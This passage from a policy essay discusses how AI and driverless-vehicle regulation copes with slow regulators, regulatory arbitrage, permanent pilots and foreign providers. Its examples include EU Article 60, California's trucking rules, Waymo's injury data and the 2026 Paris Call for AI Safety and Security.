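Regulators can be slow to learn too. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late and member states had not set up their authorities in time, as the European Parliament and Council acknowledge. The effect of a slow regulator depends on whether a company can go ahead without an answer. In California, a company can't start without a permit. Under Article 60, a plan may be approved by default if the authority is too short of staff to read it within 30 days. A lack of response should therefore never count as approval for a use whose errors come late or can't be undone. This will sometimes delay good systems, which is a reason to fund the reviewers properly, perhaps from applicants' fees.

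Regulators can learn faster by collecting early signs of trouble. California now requires self-driving car companies to report system failures, stalled cars and hard braking, so officials don't have to wait for crashes to find problems.

The harm from waiting is a more serious objection where AI is better than present practice. At the rates in Waymo's data, people have about three more injury crashes for every million miles they drive themselves instead of riding in its cars. Nobody could have known this in 2018, and the evidence exists because the company built up its mileage in stages. But now that it exists, that evidence is a reason to expand quickly on city streets. Covington points out that California's rules forbid an "unreasonable risk" but don't define it. Defining it by comparison with human drivers would require the DMV to count the crashes that delay allows as well as those that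 driverless cars cause.

An office can sometimes avoid the delay by dividing the work. If claimants wait six weeks for a decision on their benefits, the office could let the AI approve claims straight away and leave every refusal to a person. Most people would get their money sooner, and nobody would lose an income to an unchecked error. The office would overpay some claimants, but it could limit that loss by capping what the AI can approve.

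Companies can also move to places with looser rules. Although several driverless truck developers are based in California, the state lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Until April, California didn't allow heavy driverless trucks. It now requires a million test miles, of which only 200,000 must be in California, before a company can run a commercial service without a driver.

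California can learn from tests in Texas, but people in Texas bear more of the early risk. A company that moves must still follow the rules of any market it wants to serve, so a truck tested in Texas still needs a California permit to carry freight to Los Angeles. However, a state can lose the power to set such rules. Covington reports that state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn California's, and that federal law may already override some of its design requirements.

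Temporary permissions tend to become permanent. After three years of a "pilot", an organisation may no longer be able to do the work without the AI, and users will object if the service stops. The EU's exemption for systems already on the market makes permanence more likely. The usual remedy is a fixed end date, which both Article 60 and Utah's acne pilot have. But the date has little force if stopping would cause a crisis, so an authority should renew a permission only if the organisation has recently shown that it can work without the AI, for example by switching it off for a day.

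### A rival abroad

Rules on who may sell or use a system in a given place hold up best against foreign competition. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. An American or Chinese supplier would gain nothing in France by skipping a stage that its French competitor had to complete. Driverless-car permits and aircraft certification work the same way, because the vehicle has to operate where the regulator has power.

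Liability is less dependable against a foreign company, which may have no assets a local court can reach. Requiring insurance or a bond before the company enters the market largely solves this, up to the amount covered. Voluntary frameworks last only as long as companies choose to follow them.

These instruments do little about harm that doesn't involve a sale. A country can't use permits to stop agents from attacking its computers from abroad, people from downloading a dangerous model's weights, or a foreign developer from handing its research over to AI. The AI Act also exempts military systems and most research before a product's release. Governments would have to agree on limits for such uses and on a way to check that others comply.

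On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help countries learn of faults from each other sooner, since a fault that one developer finds may also exist in another's models. But the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The companies that signed can still decide for themselves which work to hand over to AI first.
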